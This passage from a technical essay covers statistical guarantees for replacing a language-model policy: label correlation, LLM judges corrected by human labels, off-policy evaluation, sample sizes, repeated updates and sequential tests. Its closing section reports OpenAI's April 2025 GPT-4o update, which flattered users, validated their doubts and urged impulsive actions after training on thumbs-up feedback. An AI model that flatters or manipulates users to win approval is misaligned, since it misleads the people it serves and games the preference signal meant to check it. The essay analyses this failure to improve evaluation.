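All these bounds assume independent comparisons. Suppose the team gets its 1,000 labels by showing 200 pairs of responses to five raters each. If one response contains an obvious error, all five raters will probably vote against it, and the last four votes add little. With $k$ labels per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between labels on the same pair, $n$ labels carry as much information as

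$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For five labels with a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 2.2, so the 1,000 labels are worth about 455.

If a team treats the labels as independent, a test meant to err 5% of the time will pass a candidate with a win rate just under one half about 13% of the time. To correct this, the team can average the five labels on each pair and treat the 200 averages as the data. With 545 wins, a $t$-test on these averages gives a lower bound of about 50.6%, compared with 51.9% if the labels were independent. More raters per pair wouldn't help much, because even unlimited labels on each of the 200 pairs would be only as informative as 667 independent labels.

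Raters cause the same problem when each one labels many pairs, because a rater who likes short answers tends to favor them throughout. If ten raters label 100 pairs each, and labels by the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 168 independent ones. This reduction applies if the claim is about people in general and not just those ten raters.

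### Adding an automated judge without trusting it

A language model can judge many more comparisons than people can for the same money. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that checking that the model mostly agrees with people, then running the test on its judgments, produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Presumably this is because an accurate judge with a slight bias toward longer answers has little random noise to mask that bias, so the bias appears as a real difference when its scores are tested.

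Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, keep the judge but use human labels to measure its error. Let $f$ be 1 if the judge picks the candidate's response and 0 if it picks the baseline's, and let $z$ be the rater's choice on the same scale. The judge scores $N$ comparisons that no person has labelled, plus $n$ that people have. The estimated win rate is

$$\hat W=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-z_i).$$

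The first term is the judge's win rate on the unlabelled comparisons, where $\tilde f_j$ are its verdicts. The second is its average error on the labelled ones. The two terms are independent, so at $\delta=0.05$ the approximate lower bound is

$$\hat W-1.645\sqrt{\frac{s_{f-z}^2}{n}+\frac{s_f^2}{N}},$$

where $s_{f-z}$ and $s_f$ are the standard deviations of the judge's errors and of its verdicts.

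For example, suppose the judge picks the candidate in 56% of 20,000 comparisons. A test on these verdicts alone would give a lower bound of 55.4%, and the candidate would easily pass. But people have labelled 800 comparisons, and on those the judge picks the candidate 55% of the time while the raters pick it only 49% of the time. The corrected estimate is $0.56-(0.55-0.49)=0.50$. If the judge agrees with the raters 80% of the time, the lower bound is about 47.4%, and the candidate fails.

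The test is valid even with an inaccurate judge, though the team will need more labels. The judge could even be the reward model that trained the candidate, because people label the candidate's own responses and the correction includes the model's errors on them. The team does have to finalize the judge before seeing the test labels, and the labelled comparisons have to be a random sample of the same prompts and the same two policies. Labels from an earlier candidate can't be reused, since the judge's error on that candidate's responses may have been different.

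### How many labels a judge replaces

Suppose the raters and the judge both choose each policy's response about half the time. Human choices then have a variance of 0.25. If the judge agrees with the raters 80% of the time, its error is $+1$ or $-1$ in 20% of comparisons and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the error is 0.20. When judge labels are plentiful, precision depends only on the variance of the error, and the team needs 20% fewer human labels for the same precision, such as 800 instead of 1,000.

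The same calculation shows that plain prediction-powered inference backfires if agreement is below 75%, because the errors then vary more than the human choices do. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat W_\lambda=\bar z+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the raters' win rate for the candidate, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled comparisons. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original estimator, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge. With plentiful judge labels, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of $z$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$, and the fraction by which the judge reduces the human labels needed is the squared correlation between judge and raters. For balanced choices, 80% agreement gives a correlation of 0.6, so the best $\lambda$ is 0.6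 and the team needs 36% fewer human labels, or 640 instead of 1,000.

Both savings shrink if judge labels are limited. With ten unlabelled comparisons for each labelled one, they fall to about 10% without weighting and 33% with it.

The savings also depend on the kind of bound the team uses. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to the corrected estimate, and the usual intervals rely on a normal approximation. *Prediction-Powered Inference* also gives versions that hold at every sample size. But the judge's errors range from $-1$ to 1, twice the range of the human choices, so a Hoeffding-type bound on those errors would need four times as many labels as one on the human choices alone. The judge can save labels only if the bound uses the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the unweighted estimate is unbiased at every sample size, but a confidence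 bound based on an unbiased estimate can still fail too often in small samples.

### Tests on language models

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured these savings for head-to-head win rates on two public sets of human votes, using every pair of models with at least 100 labels. Some judges were reward models with 2 billion or 8 billion parameters. The team trained the fine-tuned versions on human votes about models other than the one under evaluation.

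| Judge | Saving on Chatbot Arena | Saving on MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| GRM, 2 billion | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |

To check the prediction, they redrew the human labels 1,000 times at each sample size. The error of the combined estimate fell as fast as the squared correlation predicted, and its bias was negligible even though they estimated the weight from the same labels. The win rates from the judges alone were quite inaccurate, including GPT-4's.

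These savings are well below the 36% in the example because real judges agree with people less often. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the much newer GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68.34% of comparisons. On balanced choices, that rate of agreement would give a saving of about 13%, close to what Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4.

A stronger judge may not increase this by much, because raters disagree with each other. Suppose that on every prompt 70% of raters favour one response and 30% the other. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time and save only 16% of the labels. The saving is probably smaller when a candidate closely resembles its predecessor, since raters will be more divided.

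Arawjo recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Only one of the twelve results in the table reaches 0.2. His advice is for small evaluations, where the team has few labels to estimate the judge's weight from. His software does not report anything with fewer than 15 human labels, and it adjusts the weight to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. In a test with 1,000 labels, a saving of 12% is still 120 labels, which may be worth having if the judge is already running.

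He uses one demonstration to warn about validation. In the scenario, researchers combine several judges, hold out a validation set and have two people score a random subset. The combined judge reaches "substantial agreement" with the human raters, yet a test on its raw scores finds a highly significant difference where none exists.

There is less evidence on how often the corrected intervals contain the true value. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models on three question-answering benchmarks with 5% of the data labelled. Coverage was 89% on GPQA, 95% on MMLU Pro and 90% on Omni-MATH, but each figure is uncertain enough to be compatible with 95%. These benchmarks also have correct answers, unlike preferences.

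The basic method needs a random sample of human labels, which evaluation platforms often lack because they send more comparisons to closely matched or newly added models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, correct for this by dividing each label's contribution by the probability that its comparison was selected for labeling. A team whose raters label half of its coding prompts and 5% of the others could likewise count each coding label as 2 and every other label as 20.

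In large samples, their estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone. They report cost reductions of up to 53% in synthetic experiments, but part of the reduction comes from choosing cheaper models to compare, so the figure doesn't measure how many labels a test of two fixed policies would save. They also prove that, with an imperfect judge, the platform can't draw valid conclusions if it lets random sampling fall to zero.

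### Reusing labels on older policies' responses

A team that has trained several policies already has human labels on the responses of earlier ones. Off-policy evaluation uses these labels to estimate how people would judge the candidate. Suppose people have compared responses $y_i$ from an older policy $\pi_0$ with responses from the baseline. The simplest estimate, the direct method, fits a model $\hat p$ of the win probability and averages its predictions over the candidate's responses. It has the same errors as the reward model. Importance sampling instead reweights the logged outcomes $z_i$, as the 2015 procedure does with returns. The weight $w_i$ is the probability of $y_i$ under the candidate divided by its probability under $\pi_0$.

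The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods:

$$\hat W_{\mathrm{DR}}=\text{average prediction for the candidate}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(z_i-\hat p_i).$$

This is prediction-powered inference with weights, needed because the corrections come from another policy's responses. The estimate is unbiased if either the model or the weights are correct. A team that has kept the older language model can compute the weights exactly, so the main problem is variance.

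Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested estimators of this kind in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*. People rank a list of $K$ responses from the older policy, and a policy's value is the probability that the first response in its list is the one people like best. This value differs from a win rate against a baseline, but the same estimators apply. The paper also develops versions that ignore the order in which the older policy listed its responses, which reduces the variance because a given set of responses is more probable than any one ordering of it.

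In simulations with seven possible responses per prompt, the doubly robust version of this method was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. When the form was wrong, the direct method became less accurate than importance sampling, while the doubly robust methods lost less accuracy.

A later experiment used 500 real prompts, with the small language model Phi3 as the older policy and mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3 as the new one. Evaluation gets harder as Llama3's share grows. With lists of more than two responses, importance sampling over sets did best. With pairs, the direct method did well, but only because the true values were mostly near 0.5, so always guessing 0.5 was nearly right. This result doesn't support using the direct method to test whether a new policy is no worse, because that test has to detect small departures from 0.5. Each policy also had only seven responses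 to choose from, which keeps the importance weights far smaller than they would be for free text.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with many steps in which people give one rating at the end. Its method divides the rating among the steps, requiring the parts to add up to the total and similar situations to get similar amounts. These amounts are then used as the rewards in standard off-policy estimators.

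One experiment used a tutoring system that decided, for each of 12 problems, whether a student should work alone, get hints or see the solution. The human outcome was the student's gain between two exams. The logs covered 1,148 students over four years, and the task was to predict the results of four policies used with 140 students in the fifth year. With importance sampling, the average error was 0.57, compared with 0.77 when the whole outcome counted as a reward at the last step. The rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.40 to 0.80.

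The new method did not help pick a better policy, though. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate led to a loss of 0.41 with the method and 0.36 without it, a difference well within the noise. Each policy's true value is itself an average over about 35 students.

In the other experiment, four patients with Parkinson's disease tried brain-stimulation policies, and the outcome measure combined a satisfaction rating with measures of hand speed and tremor. The new method again reduced the errors and improved the ranking. For all four patients, policies with a higher engineered reward tended to have worse human outcomes (correlations between −0.28 and −0.60, with six policies per patient), so the engineered reward would have been a poor substitute for measuring those outcomes. Neither experiment produced a lower confidence bound, which a safety test needs.

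A valid bound from logs is possible, because reweighted wins are never negative and the capped inequality for reweighted returns therefore applies. The difficulty is that a few labels can end up with most of the weight. Suppose the team has 10,000 logged comparisons, and 1% of them involve the kind of response that the candidate gives much more often. If those have a weight of 50 and the rest about 0.5, the usual formula for effective sample size,

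$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

gives about 400. With a true win rate of 54.5% that is the same for both kinds of response, the capped inequality would typically give a lower bound of about 40% at $\delta=0.05$. The 1,000 new comparisons gave 50.6% even with Hoeffding's inequality.

If the older policy never gives the candidate's new responses, the logs contain no information about them. Importance sampling then counts them as losses, so the candidate is likely to fail the test, while the direct method relies on the model's predictions, which the logs cannot check. Training with the chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues would make logs of the starting policy's responses more useful, because the penalty limits how much more likely a response can become, and therefore limits the importance weights.

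## How many labels a guarantee costs

A team has to decide how many head-to-head comparisons to pay for before it knows how well the candidate will do. If it buys too few, even a candidate that is better than the baseline will probably fail the test, and the team will keep the baseline despite having paid for the labels.

### Sample size for one test

Let $p$ be the candidate's true win rate and $n$ the number of independent comparisons, with no ties. The observed win rate is approximately normal around $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The candidate passes if its observed win rate is at least $z_{1-\delta}$ standard errors above one half, where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for $\delta=0.05$). To pass 80% of the time, its true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting $p-\tfrac12$ equal to $z_{1-\delta}+0.84$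 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\delta}+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

| True win rate | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.01$ | $\delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 148 | 241 | 371 |
| 55% | 612 | 994 | 1,530 |
| 52% | 3,858 | 6,262 | 9,647 |
| 51% | 15,450 | 25,080 | 38,633 |

Lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of fifty but takes only 2.5 times as many labels. Small improvements take many labels to detect, because halving the amount by which the candidate's win rate exceeds one half quadruples the number needed. With 1,000 labels and $\delta=0.05$, a candidate with a true win rate of 52% passes only about 35% of the time.

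A higher chance of passing also requires more labels. At a win rate of 55%, an 80% chance requires 612 labels and a 90% chance requires 848. But a candidate exactly as good as the baseline passes only 5% of the time, however many labels the team collects.

Using Hoeffding's inequality as the bound raises the number of labels needed from 612 to about 1,079 for a 55% win rate, and from 3,858 to about 6,760 for a 52% win rate. The exact binomial bound needs almost no extra labels, since with 612 it still passes the 55% candidate 79% of the time. These figures count only decided comparisons. If raters call 40% of pairs a tie, getting 612 decided comparisons takes about 1,020 labels.

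### How close real comparisons are

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a similar formula, $n\approx2.63/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, for the number of votes a two-sided test needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference. The paper applies it to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decided votes each. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the votes, a gap that 26 votes would usually be enough to detect. In six of the pairs, it won 60% or less. Its median lead over one half in those six was 7.2 percentage points, which would take about 506 votes to detect. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were this close, and their median lead of 3.7 points would take 1,878 votes.

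These pairs are different models, not successive versions of one model. If a candidate is trained from the baseline with a penalty for moving away from it, the two will probably be more evenly matched than the median pair, so a team should expect to need hundreds or thousands of labels.

Lee suggests estimating the number of labels needed from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, and the formula then gives 731. But a win rate based on 50 comparisons has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A true rate of 63% would require only about 156 comparisons, and a true rate of 50% would mean there was no difference to find. A team can identify a large improvement with a pilot this small, but can't use it to decide whether to collect 700 labels or 7,000. It makes more sense to choose the smallest improvement that would justify replacing the baseline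 and collect enough labels to detect it.

Lee also suggests that a team short of labels switch to a curated set of prompts, which he says produces wider margins. His figures are mixed. Among models compared on both, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench, but the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles of the margins were all slightly smaller on MT-Bench. A guarantee obtained on curated prompts would also apply only to those prompts, not to the ones users type.

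### Careless raters

Suppose raters flip a share $\eta$ of their answers at random. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with noisy preference labels, uses the formula for what this does to a preference probability:

$$p' = p+(1-2p)\,\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

If raters flip a quarter of their answers, the candidate's measured lead halves. A true win rate of 55% appears as 52.5%, and the team needs about 2,467 labels instead of 612, roughly four times as many. If they flip a tenth, the team needs about 960.

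As long as $\eta$ is below one half, random flips can't turn a losing candidate into a winning one, so the guarantee still holds and the team doesn't need to know $\eta$. Training methods that correct for flips often need to know $\eta$. For example, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory and tunes it by cross-validation in practice.

One label from a rater who never flips an answer is worth about four from raters who flip a quarter of theirs, so careful raters can save money even if their labels cost two or three times as much. Asking three careless raters about each pair and taking the majority cuts the flip rate from 25% to 16%, but the test then needs about 1,300 pairs and 3,900 labels, compared with 2,467 labels if each rater sees a different pair.

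More labels can't fix mistakes that raters share. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater's competence with two numbers, which measure how consistently the rater picks the behaviour that seems better and how close the rater's idea of "better" is to the true reward. More labels make up for inconsistency, but if the rater's idea of "better" is wrong, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of that idea.

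Correlation between labels can also make a small difference impossible to detect, because any number of labels with pairwise correlation $\rho$ gives no more information than $1/\rho$ independent labels. Detecting a 5-point lead at Lee's standard requires 1,051 independent labels, so he calculates that a correlation of 0.001 makes it undetectable. He found almost no correlation among Arena votes on the same prompt, but he didn't check votes by the same person.

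### Dividing labels between training and testing

More training labels should produce a better candidate, which is easier to pass, but they leave fewer labels for the test. Suppose the team has $N$ labels and uses $m$ of them for training, and the candidate's lead over one half grows in proportion to $m^a$. The chance of passing depends on the lead multiplied by $\sqrt{N-m}$, so the team should maximise $m^{2a}(N-m)$. The best share for training is

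$$\frac mN=\frac{2a}{1+2a}.$$

If doubling the training labels increases the lead by 41% ($a=\tfrac12$), half the labels should go to training. If it increases the lead by 19% ($a=\tfrac14$), a third should. The one-fifth share that Thomas and colleagues used in 2015 is best if doubling the training labels increases the lead by only 9%.

The exact split matters little unless the test set becomes very small. With 1,000 labels, $a=\tfrac14$, and a lead of 5 points after training on a third of the labels, the candidate passes 83% of the time. Training on a fifth or half of the labels gives about 80%, but training on four fifths gives only 55%.

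This calculation covers only the chance of passing. A team that also cares how good the new policy is might use somewhat more labels for training. If it trains on labels it already has, it can use all the new labels for the test.

The head-to-head test needs a finished candidate, so the team buys the training labels first. It can hold some back to check that training is working, and abandon a weak candidate before paying for a test.

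### Choosing which comparisons to label

A team can also use fewer training labels by choosing the pairs that will improve the reward model most, as Chen and colleagues did with their simulated running robot.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the idea to a language model. It represents uncertainty about the weights in the reward model's last layer with a normal distribution around their fitted values. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses. The method draws one set of weights at random from the distribution and picks the response that scores highest under those weights. It then pairs that response with another strong response, the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or one that balances the two criteria.

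With 1,400 labels, the method's five settings produced reward models that predicted 57.7% to 59.7% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for one trained on randomly chosen pairs. With 3,500 labels, the best setting reached 63.5% and random choice 54.9%. This evidence is thin. The first comparison averages three runs, and the second is a single run in which random choice did worse than it had with fewer labels. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model supplied the preferences in place of raters. Cercola and colleagues also didn't test whether the better reward model led to a better policy.

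Choosing each comparison based on the last answer is often impractical. Agnihotri and colleagues call it infeasible for RLHF because companies usually collect preferences in fixed batches. Cercola and colleagues compromise by updating their reward model only after every 200 labels.

A team can't choose test comparisons this freely, because the win rate has to reflect the prompts the policy will receive. It can sample some kinds of prompt more often if it reweights the results, but this saves few labels. Oversampling helps most when verdicts vary more on some kinds of prompt than on others, and they vary about equally when the two policies are nearly even on every kind.

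Lee reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He proves that if two models differ by similar amounts across all types of prompt, no way of allocating a fixed budget does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to its frequency. If the differences are concentrated in a few types, a small screening round can find them and save labels. But the differences in his theorem can go in either direction, so screening could just as well find the prompts on which the candidate is worse, and the team would still have to estimate the average win rate.

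### Finding the best policy is a different goal

Much of the work on active data collection aims to find the best policy, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding one worse than the predecessor. An example is PSPL, an algorithm that Agnihotri and colleagues published in its final form in May 2026. It uses existing preference labels to form a posterior over the reward function and the environment's dynamics. In each round it draws two pairs of reward function and dynamics from the posterior, computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies once and asks a rater which run was better. After the last round it returns the best policy for the most probable pair.

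PSPL's guarantee bounds the returned policy's expected shortfall from the best possible policy, and the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$ with $K$ rounds. It doesn't compare the returned policy with the baseline. If the best possible performance is 1 and the baseline achieves 0.98, a shortfall of 0.05 would be a good result for a method of this kind, but the new policy would be 0.03 worse than the one it replaced. PSPL also always returns a policy, so it can't output "no solution found".

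Finding the best policy can also take far more labels than finding one that beats the baseline. Suppose two candidates have true win rates of 60% and 59% against the baseline. Showing that the first is better than the baseline takes about 148 labels at $\delta=0.05$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first candidate would beat the second about 51% of the time, and showing which is better would take about 14,000 labels. A team that only wants to avoid a policy worse than the baseline can adopt either candidate.

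A team can pursue both goals by running PSPL to find a candidate and then testing it against the baseline with new labels, because the guarantee holds however the candidate was found.

### Repeated updates

Teams usually update a policy many times, and each test is another chance of a mistake. If each of $k$ tests has a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the chance that at least one passes a worse policy is at most $k\delta$. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gave this bound as $2\delta$ for any number of updates. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to $k\delta$, capped at 1. Ten updates at 5% each can have up to a 50% chance of at least one failure, whereas the misprinted formula gives 10%.

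Thomas points out that $k\delta$ may be too pessimistic, but leaves open whether the smaller bound $1-(1-\delta)^k$ holds for that algorithm, because its updates share training data. The smaller bound holds if every test uses new labels collected after the candidate is final, because each test errs with probability at most $\delta$ regardless of earlier results. For ten updates with $\delta = 5\%$, the smaller bound is about 40% instead of 50%. The two bounds are almost equal at the small values of $\delta$ that a careful team would use.

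To keep the total risk for ten updates at 5%, the team can set $\delta=0.005$ for each. With a true win rate of 55%, each test then takes about 1,156 labels instead of 612. For a hundred updates, each test takes about 1,690. If the team doesn't know how many updates there will be, it can give the $j$-th update a risk of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$, where $\delta$ is now the 5% total, because these shares never add up to more than $\delta$. The first test then takes about 730 labels and the tenth about 1,800.

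Collecting new data after every update also helps. Thomas and colleagues ran their procedure repeatedly on Mountain Car, always using the policy that looked best so far to generate the next runs. With 200 runs in total and either of the two approximate bounds, average performance was between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 when the initial policy generated all the data. The later runs came from better policies, which made it easier to evaluate even better ones.

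### Small losses that add up

A candidate that is only as good as the baseline needs far fewer labels to pass if the test tolerates a small loss. Without a tolerance, such a candidate almost always fails. If the team accepts any win rate of at least 45%, 618 labels give the candidate an 80% chance of passing at $\delta=0.05$. If the team raises the minimum to 48%, the same chance requires 3,864 labels.

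But tolerated losses add up over successive updates. Suppose each of ten updates produces a policy that wins exactly 48% of comparisons against its predecessor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if each update lowers reward by the same amount on every prompt, the final policy would win only 31% of comparisons against the original.

Researchers who test new drugs against existing ones call this "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured the share of sick patients that the software detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

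In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them. Every update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently allowed this decline, and the final software was clearly worse than the original on both measures.

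Comparing each update only with the original version also has a drawback, because the software can lose everything it has gained since then. This rule gave the worst results of those compared in a second simulation, where proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better.

Feng and colleagues' proposed remedy is to require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The comparisons start with the oldest version and stop at the first failure. As with groups of raters, there is no need to divide $\delta$ among the versions, because an update has to pass every comparison.

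Diagnostic software can be tested against many earlier versions with one set of labels, since a patient's confirmed diagnosis can be used to score every version. A preference label compares only two responses, so testing a candidate against ten earlier policies takes ten sets of labels. Testing it against only the immediate predecessor and one fixed older policy takes two.

Feng and colleagues also address the shrinking share of $\delta$ left for each new test in a long series. They limit the expected number of bad approvals among recent updates (to 0.2 over a window of 15 in their simulations), rather than the chance of ever making one. Once a test leaves the window, its share of $\delta$ can be used again. A second version frees more $\delta$ whenever an update proves to be a real improvement. These rules let a team keep updating indefinitely, but they permit occasional bad approvals over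 a long enough period.

### Reusing test data

A head-to-head test set mostly can't be reused for several updates, because a new candidate gives new responses that nobody has compared. Expensive labels make reuse more tempting when the same data can score any policy, as with recorded runs.

Thomas and colleagues proposed one version of their repeated procedure that discards the test runs after each successful update, and another that keeps them. Keeping them makes later tests larger, but it also lets the old test data influence new candidates, because those data determined which policy came into use, and that policy generated the training data for the next candidate. The guarantee for the second version therefore holds only up to the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues still recommend this version because they expect the influence to be small compared with the caution built into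 the capped inequality.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) offers a way to keep the guarantee when test data are reused. If a developer learns only whether each candidate passed, they can propose only a limited number of different candidates. The first is fixed, the second depends on one yes-or-no result, the third on two, and so on, so there are at most $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ possible candidates over ten tests. A bound on the chance of wrongly passing any of these also covers the ones the developer actually proposes.

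Simply dividing $\delta$ by 1,023 requires a test set about 3.6 times as large as a single test would need. Ten separate test sets, each at one tenth of $\delta$, would together be about 19 times as large. The paper reports that its procedures, which divide $\delta$ more cleverly, approve a higher share of acceptable updates than earlier methods do. The saving over separate test sets depends on the developer seeing only the verdicts. If the developer also sees the scores or reads the test cases, the number of possible candidates is no longer small.

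### Looking at results as labels arrive

The sample sizes so far assume that the team runs the test only once, after the last label. Suppose the team instead runs a 5% test after every 100 labels, up to 1,000, and adopts the candidate the first time it passes. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would then pass about 17% of the time. With no limit on the number of labels, it would be certain to pass eventually.

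If the team needs only a few looks, it can plan them and divide $\delta$ among them. With ten looks at $\delta=0.005$ each, 1,156 labels in total give a 55% candidate at least an 80% chance of passing. A 60% candidate will usually pass by the third look, after about 350 labels. Group-sequential tests, which medical researchers use, divide $\delta$ more efficiently, but *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that they require the looks to be fixed in advance and rely on a normal approximation.

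A confidence sequence permits a look after every label. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(\mu\in \mathrm{CI}_t\text{ for all }t\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

Because all the intervals are simultaneously correct with this probability, the team can stop at any point, for any reason, or continue past its planned stopping point.

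*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a simple way to build a bound that holds at every sample size. It applies Hoeffding's inequality at each sample size and divides $\delta$ among them in shares that sum to at most $\delta$. The resulting bound is valid but wide. With shares proportional to $1/n^2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin after 1,000 labels is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a single check planned in advance.

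A betting argument gives a sharper test. The team starts with a capital of 1 and bets a tenth of its current capital on the candidate in each comparison, at even odds. A win multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If the true win rate is one half or less, the capital doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can check the capital after every label and adopt the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20, with a failure probability of at most 5%.

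If the true win rate is 55%, this test takes about 610 labels on average. Half of such tests finish within about 460 labels and 80% within about 870. At a win rate of 60%, the average falls to about 200, whereas a fixed test planned for a 55% win rate would still use 612. At a win rate of 52%, a tenth of the capital is too much to bet and the capital tends to shrink, so practical methods combine bets of several sizes. Placing similar bets against every possible win rate, and keeping the rates that no bet has ruled out, gives a confidence sequence.

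The test also needs a limit on the number of labels, or it could run forever on a candidate that is no better than the baseline. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares robot controllers, has the evaluator set the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. The method then looks for the stopping rule that needs the fewest trials on average without exceeding that error rate. In later robot comparisons, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential testing saved 25% to 35% of the evaluations, or about 500 to 700 simulations. The savings may be larger or smaller when people compare text, depending on how closely matched the candidate and the baseline are.

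The same methods can be used with several policies or with an automated judge. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) keeps a list of the policies that could still be the best and removes the others as evidence accumulates. In a simulation with six policies, one of which had generated the data, it removed the clearly worse ones early and identified the best within 5,000 observations. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) corrects cheap automated scores with human audits. Whether a case is audited can depend on its score and on all earlier results, as long as every case has some minimum chance of an audit. The lower that minimum, the wider the confidence sequence, because each audit has to represent more unaudited cases.

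A confidence sequence lets the team check one candidate policy as often as it likes, but if the team changes the policy after a disappointing result, it has to start a new test with its own share of $\delta$. To allow for ten candidates at a total $\delta$ of 5%, each candidate's capital would have to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes about 1,070 labels on average at a win rate of 55%.

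## How a guarantee can hold and the new policy still be worse

The failure probability $\delta$ limits the risk that an unlucky sample makes a worse policy look acceptable. But a team can also adopt a worse policy after measuring the win rate correctly, if raters prefer worse responses. Suppose a candidate wins 52% of comparisons because raters like its confident tone, although its answers are less accurate than the baseline's. At $\delta=0.05$ it passes about 35% of the time with 1,000 labels and 99% with 10,000, so collecting more labels makes the wrong decision more likely.

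### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the updated model was too eager to please, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

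OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

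Offline tests generally looked good before the release. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

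OpenAI gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't rule out that the trial result was partly luck. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, published on April 29, instead says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If so, the trial correctly measured what users liked at first, and a larger trial would have made the case for release look even stronger.

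A team can tell these two kinds of error apart by measuring again. If it repeats the test with new labels and the result reverses, one of the results was probably due to chance. If the result stays the same, but experts with more time reach the opposite judgment about the same responses, the test is measuring the wrong quantity.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase and training feedback that heavily weights long-term satisfaction. Both accounts appeared within a week of the rollback, too early to report whether any of these changes worked.

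### When people ask for different things

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A test on older prompts would give these requests too little weight.

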